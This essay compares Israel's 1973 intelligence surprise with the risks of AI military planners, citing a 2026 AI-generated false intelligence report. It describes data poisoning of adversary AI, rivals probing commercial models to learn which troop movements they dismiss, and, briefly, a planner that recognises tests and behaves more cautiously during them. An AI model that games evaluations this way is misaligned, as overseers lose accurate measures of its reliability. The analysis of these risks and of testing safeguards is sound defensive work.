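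In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report written with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. Schuler (2026) describes the sequence in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look trustworthy. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying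 intelligence and stopped the operation.

As in 1973, officers relied on a confident estimate without seeing how little evidence supported it. The two cases differ in most other ways. Nobody is known to have misled the chatbot, and it was wrong about a cargo, whereas Aman was wrong about a government's intentions. The chatbot also raised a false alarm, which officials had a chance to catch because people tend to check before they board a foreign ship. If an AI planner mistook an invasion force for an exercise, no aircraft would take off and nothing would prompt officials to check the assessment.

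American officials also worry about deliberate deception. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports such a warning from a special operations leader. Bresnick and Probasco argue that reliance on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, and the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) urges the United States to secretly corrupt the data used by its adversaries' AI systems. Simpler tricks are still in use. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, in Ukraine, in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. These examples all depend on false information, which a rival who conditions a planner with real exercises does not need.

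### Why an AI planner could be easier to condition

A command that replaced many analysts with one model might lose the people who would have disagreed. By 5 October 1973, most senior analysts on Egypt and Syria in Aman's research division reportedly thought war was highly likely or certain, but the government did not know this. Suppose five analysts each have a 40 per cent chance of seeing through a cover exercise. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 8 per cent. Five copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake because they have the same training, so the chance that they all miss it would stay near 60 per cent.

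Real analysts read the same files and talk to one another, so their advantage is smaller than this. Aman's analysts did at least disagree in 1973, but Aman wasted that advantage by keeping the disagreement to itself. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls the danger "algorithmic monoculture" and argues that when everyone uses similar models, fewer people are likely to notice deception or surprise.

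A rival might also be able to experiment on an AI planner, whereas Egypt had to infer Israel's beliefs from interviews. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited an official who said that the Pentagon had recently adopted a version of one of Google's Gemini models within four days of the model going on sale to the public. A rival with access to the commercial version could give it descriptions of thousands of invented troop movements and record which ones it classed as harmless. The answers would be an imperfect guide, because the military version would have secret data and its own instructions. The rival also might not know which model to study, since the Pentagon has cleared eight companies to supply AI for its most secret networks.

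Models also change quickly. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, so a quirk that a rival found in one model might not exist in the next. New models would be less of a problem for a rival who had spent ten years holding harmless exercises, because each one would be trained on the same record of those exercises or retrieve it from the same archive.

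The rival would want to know whether its exercises still caused alarm. Egypt could judge this only from the Israeli press and its own lookouts, but public data on ships and flights now reveals much more. A Chinese firm says it used such data to follow more than 100 American warships and record over 100,000 military-related movements in early 2026, according to an April report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is the firm's own boast, but a rival would not need such detail to notice that the other side had stopped sending ships to sea every time the rival held an exercise.

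Finally, commanders may trust an AI planner too much. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. A prime minister deciding whether to mobilise would probably ask more questions than an operator at a screen. But being able to question Zeira freely did not help Meir and Dayan much. According to an official US Department of Defense history, after his repeated assurances they believed they would have clear intelligence at least two days before an attack. Officers might find a machine easier to contradict, because it cannot humiliate them in a meeting or block their promotion.

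### Why it could be harder

An AI planner could give separate probabilities to an ordinary exercise, a raid, a small war for a strip of the canal bank and a full campaign for Sinai, then revise all four with each new report, rather than having to choose one theory and defend it. The Concept left out the small war. Including it would have helped Aman only if Aman had given it a reasonable probability from the start.

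Unlike Zeira, a model also has no career to protect, but the people who buy, build and run it do. A company hoping to renew its contract, or an officer who championed the system, may want to limit embarrassing false alarms, and could do so by raising the probability at which the system gives a warning.

Aman explained the warning signs away one by one. An AI planner could read every report on both fronts in minutes and estimate how likely they would be, taken together, if no war were coming. But it can use only the information it receives. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an inquiry into a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not share information. In 1973 Lieutenant Siman-Tov's papers stayed at Southern Command, and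 King Hussein's remark about Egypt dropped out of the discussions. An AI planner at Aman's headquarters might not have received either.

For this reason, it makes sense to judge an AI planner together with the people and data around it, as Pfaff proposes in *Fighting with Data* (2026). The test is whether they jointly represent the situation well, reason soundly from it and learn from the results. Aman represented the front well, because it counted the guns correctly, but it reasoned badly about what they were for. When May 1973 passed without war, it learned to trust its theory more.

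The most useful difference is that developers can test an AI planner on a thousand invented crises, half of them ending in an attack, and then adjust it, which nobody could have done with Zeira.

### Testing the likenesses

The United States does not yet rely on a single AI planner as Israel relied on Aman. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. This is a weakness when an analyst's chatbot misidentifies a cargo, but it makes it harder for a rival to mislead every system at once. Separate systems can still make the same mistake, however. Washington had several intelligence agencies in 1973, and Cohen and Davis find that the government as a whole assumed Israeli deterrence would hold. Similarly, eight models that all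 read the same battlefield map would all lack whatever information it left out.

The comparison is also weak because Israel's assumption was publicly known. Israeli leaders told reporters what they believed, so the Egyptians could be fairly confident that they were feeding the right belief. An AI planner's assumptions may not exist in words. Training spreads them across billions of numbers, and the system's own operators may discover them only by testing. This makes the assumptions harder for a rival to exploit, but also harder to criticize than the Concept, since anyone who read the Concept could say which of its two propositions was doubtful.

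The comparison holds much better for the cost of an alert, which falls on the country whether a person or an AI gives the warning. Reservists still leave their jobs, and critics still complain afterwards. AI could make this worse by watching more places. A system that checks 50 borders every week and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the checks would produce 26 false alarms a year, far more than the two Israel had before October 1973. A command with that many false alarms would soon want a higher threshold for raising one.

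The closest match between 1973 and AI military planning may be the trust that a correct forecast earns. Shai (2020) writes that the Israeli army, besides holding the Concept, believed that its own strength deterred Egypt and Syria from a major war, and that this belief gained most of its force when the "no war" estimate of April 1973 came true. But a correct forecast of peace is poor evidence of skill. If one careful analyst raises a false alarm in one quiet month out of ten, and another predicts peace whatever happens, then in quiet months the first is right 90 per cent of the time and the second is always right. A correct forecast of peace is therefore slight evidence that the forecaster is the one who always predicts peace.

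An AI planner could gain this kind of trust much faster than Zeira did. It might make thousands of correct calls about fuel, shipping and targets before anyone asked it about an enemy's intentions. Commanders could easily assume that it judged intentions just as well, although those judgments would be almost untested.

### What has no counterpart

Some of what went wrong in 1973 depended on the choices of one man, Zeira. He left the telephone taps in Egypt switched off and let Elazar believe they were working. He told the Agranat Commission that he had counted on such sources to show him if the analysts were mistaken, so he had a good test of the Concept and chose not to use it.

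It is hard to find an equivalent in an AI planner to the source that was held in reserve in 1973 without Elazar's knowledge. A model might recommend keeping a source in reserve, but an officer would still have to decide, and a chief of staff in Elazar's position could check a log to see whether the source was on. The closest danger is that people will keep a secret source out of the system to protect it. The planner would then treat the absence of reports as a sign that nothing was happening, unless someone had told it that it wasn't receiving reports from that source.

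An AI planner also brings problems that Aman did not. In 2026 the Pentagon banned Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on its use. Israel could dismiss Aman's director, but the directorate was part of its own military, so no supplier could withdraw it. When a command changes models, the new one may have different blind spots, and officers may trust it because the old one was reliable.

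### Assumptions that expire, and signs fixed in advance

Planners cannot work without assumptions, as Jerusalem Strategic Tribune points out in criticizing the Concept as an explanation for the surprise, but they can give each assumption an expiry date. A command could record the assumption that "Egypt will wait for long-range bombers", attach the supporting documents, and stop its AI planner from using it after 12 months unless somebody renews it with newer evidence.

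Brookings recommends something similar for human analysts: a separate session in which they state and challenge their basic assumptions with the help of outsiders. It thinks such a session before the 1973 war would have led Israel to reconsider what Egypt counted as victory. That may be too hopeful, since Shalev testified that he had been ready to re-examine the Concept from time to time, yet his estimates never departed from it. Aman could have renewed the Concept in late 1972 just by noting that the bombers had not arrived.

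An expiry date would have helped only if renewal required recent evidence that Sadat still held to his old condition. Aman would have struggled to provide it, because Marwan's minutes dated from 1971 and his later reports suggested that Sadat had dropped the condition. Such a rule would also take staff time and occasionally discard a sound assumption. It is suited to written assumptions, whereas one that a model absorbed in training would have to be discovered before anyone could give it an expiry date.

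Brookings also suggests reviewing assumptions after successes as well as disasters. Aman had an ideal opportunity to do this in the summer of 1973, after May had passed without an attack. Its analysts might have asked whether Sadat had never meant to attack or had only postponed it, and the two answers would have had very different implications for October.

Deciding in advance which signs would count against the Concept would probably have helped more. The usual objection is that believers in the Concept would have written the list and left out the sign that mattered. A command could avoid this with a general rule that raises readiness by one step if the official explanation cannot account for a major event within six hours. Zeira admitted on 5 October that he did not know why Soviet aircraft had come for the advisers' families. A call-up at nine that morning would have started 29 hours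 before the attack, five more than the 24 Elazar wanted for calling up all the reserve units.

An AI planner could apply such a rule without embarrassment, but it would also be very good at producing explanations. Asked why the Soviets were leaving, a language model could give ten plausible reasons in seconds. The rule would therefore have to require evidence for any explanation, and someone other than the planner would have to judge it. The rule would also produce more alerts, and a rival who learned the list of signs could stage them without attacking until the command dropped them from the list. Hamas may have unknowingly done this with the SIM cards in Gaza.

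### A second assessor, and trials on invented histories

The intelligence branches of the Israeli navy and of Northern Command both correctly concluded that the preparations they were watching were for war. Neither had access to all the secret sources that Aman's research division relied on. This may have helped them, because the Concept came from those sources.

A second AI planner should therefore use different data from the first, as well as come from a different developer. A command could give one system the full history of the rival's exercises and the other only the present deployment. In October 1973 the system without the history would have had data on five Egyptian divisions, about 1,100 guns and crossing equipment near the water, and would probably have estimated a high chance of attack. It would probably have done the same in earlier autumns, because Egypt's exercises then also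 rehearsed a crossing. Its estimate would be useful mainly for comparison. If it rose well above the previous year's figure while the other system's estimate stayed low, officers would know that the low estimate came from the history of exercises and not from anything at the canal.

The command would pay for two systems that would often give different answers. It would need to decide beforehand what to do when they disagreed. Otherwise, officers would pick the answer they preferred, and Meir and Dayan might well have picked the reassuring one.

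Trials could measure how much a run of harmless exercises affects a planner. Developers would write two histories of an invented border, both ending in the same week of troop movements, but only one including five earlier exercises of a similar kind that led to no attack. If the planner puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent without the exercises and 2 per cent with them, some of that fall is reasonable. The developers then add an evacuation of foreign families to the final week, having set the scenario so that this is ten times as likely before a war as before an exercise. The estimate of 2 per cent should rise to about 17 per cent. If it barely moves, the planner has learned to explain away signs that the exercises never included.

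The 1973 war would be a poor test of an AI planner, because any modern language model has been trained on accounts of it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a single demonstration can miss an AI system's weak points, and recommends testing in many scenarios, including some with inputs designed to confuse the system. The results could still mislead. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recalls the cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode until it was over. A planner that can recognise a test might likewise be more cautious during it than in ordinary use.

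Such trials probably would not have helped Israel, even if Aman had had a planner to test. The people writing the invented histories would have believed the Concept themselves, so their wars would have begun only after the bombers arrived. A planner that had learned to expect no war before then would have passed. An outsider would have to write some of the histories, preferably someone paid to beat the planner.

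Good trials also take time, and current American policy allows little of it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made AI reliability one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry found that it named no office to ensure reliability and provided no money for it, while requiring new models to be deployed within a month. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends setting standards for reliability and monitoring when a military buys such a system, and training the commanders who will use it. A command that followed this advice might have to use an older model for several months while a rival moved to a newer one.

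### Readiness that depends less on the estimate

A country can also reduce the harm from a mistaken estimate by basing its readiness on what the opponent's army could do that week. The opponent then gains less by shaping what the planner expects. The Agranat Commission thought Elazar should have done this by ordering a partial mobilisation at the start of October to match the forces opposite.

This safeguard would probably have helped the most in 1973, because Aman counted the enemy's forces accurately even though it misjudged Sadat. But it would not have corrected Elazar's confidence in the regular army, and a commander with that confidence will see little need for more forces.

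The cost of responding to an opponent's moves depends on how often the opponent makes them. On the earlier illustrative scale, full mobilisation costs 1 and a surprise attack causes a loss of 20. If a partial call-up costs 0.3 and would prevent half that loss, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of attack is above 3 per cent. Answering all six autumn exercises from 1968 to 1973 this way would have cost 1.8 in total and prevented a loss of 10. But if Israel had also answered each of Egypt's 22 reserve call-ups in 1973, that year alone would have cost 6.6, and an opponent who noticed that Israel always responded could have ordered more call-ups.

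Partial call-ups can also frighten the other side. If two rivals both respond to capability, an exercise by one leads to a call-up by the other, which then looks to the first like a reason for a larger deployment. AI planners on both sides could go through several rounds of this before their governments had discussed the first round. A command would need to limit how often it responds automatically, and beyond that limit it would again have to estimate what the opponent intended.
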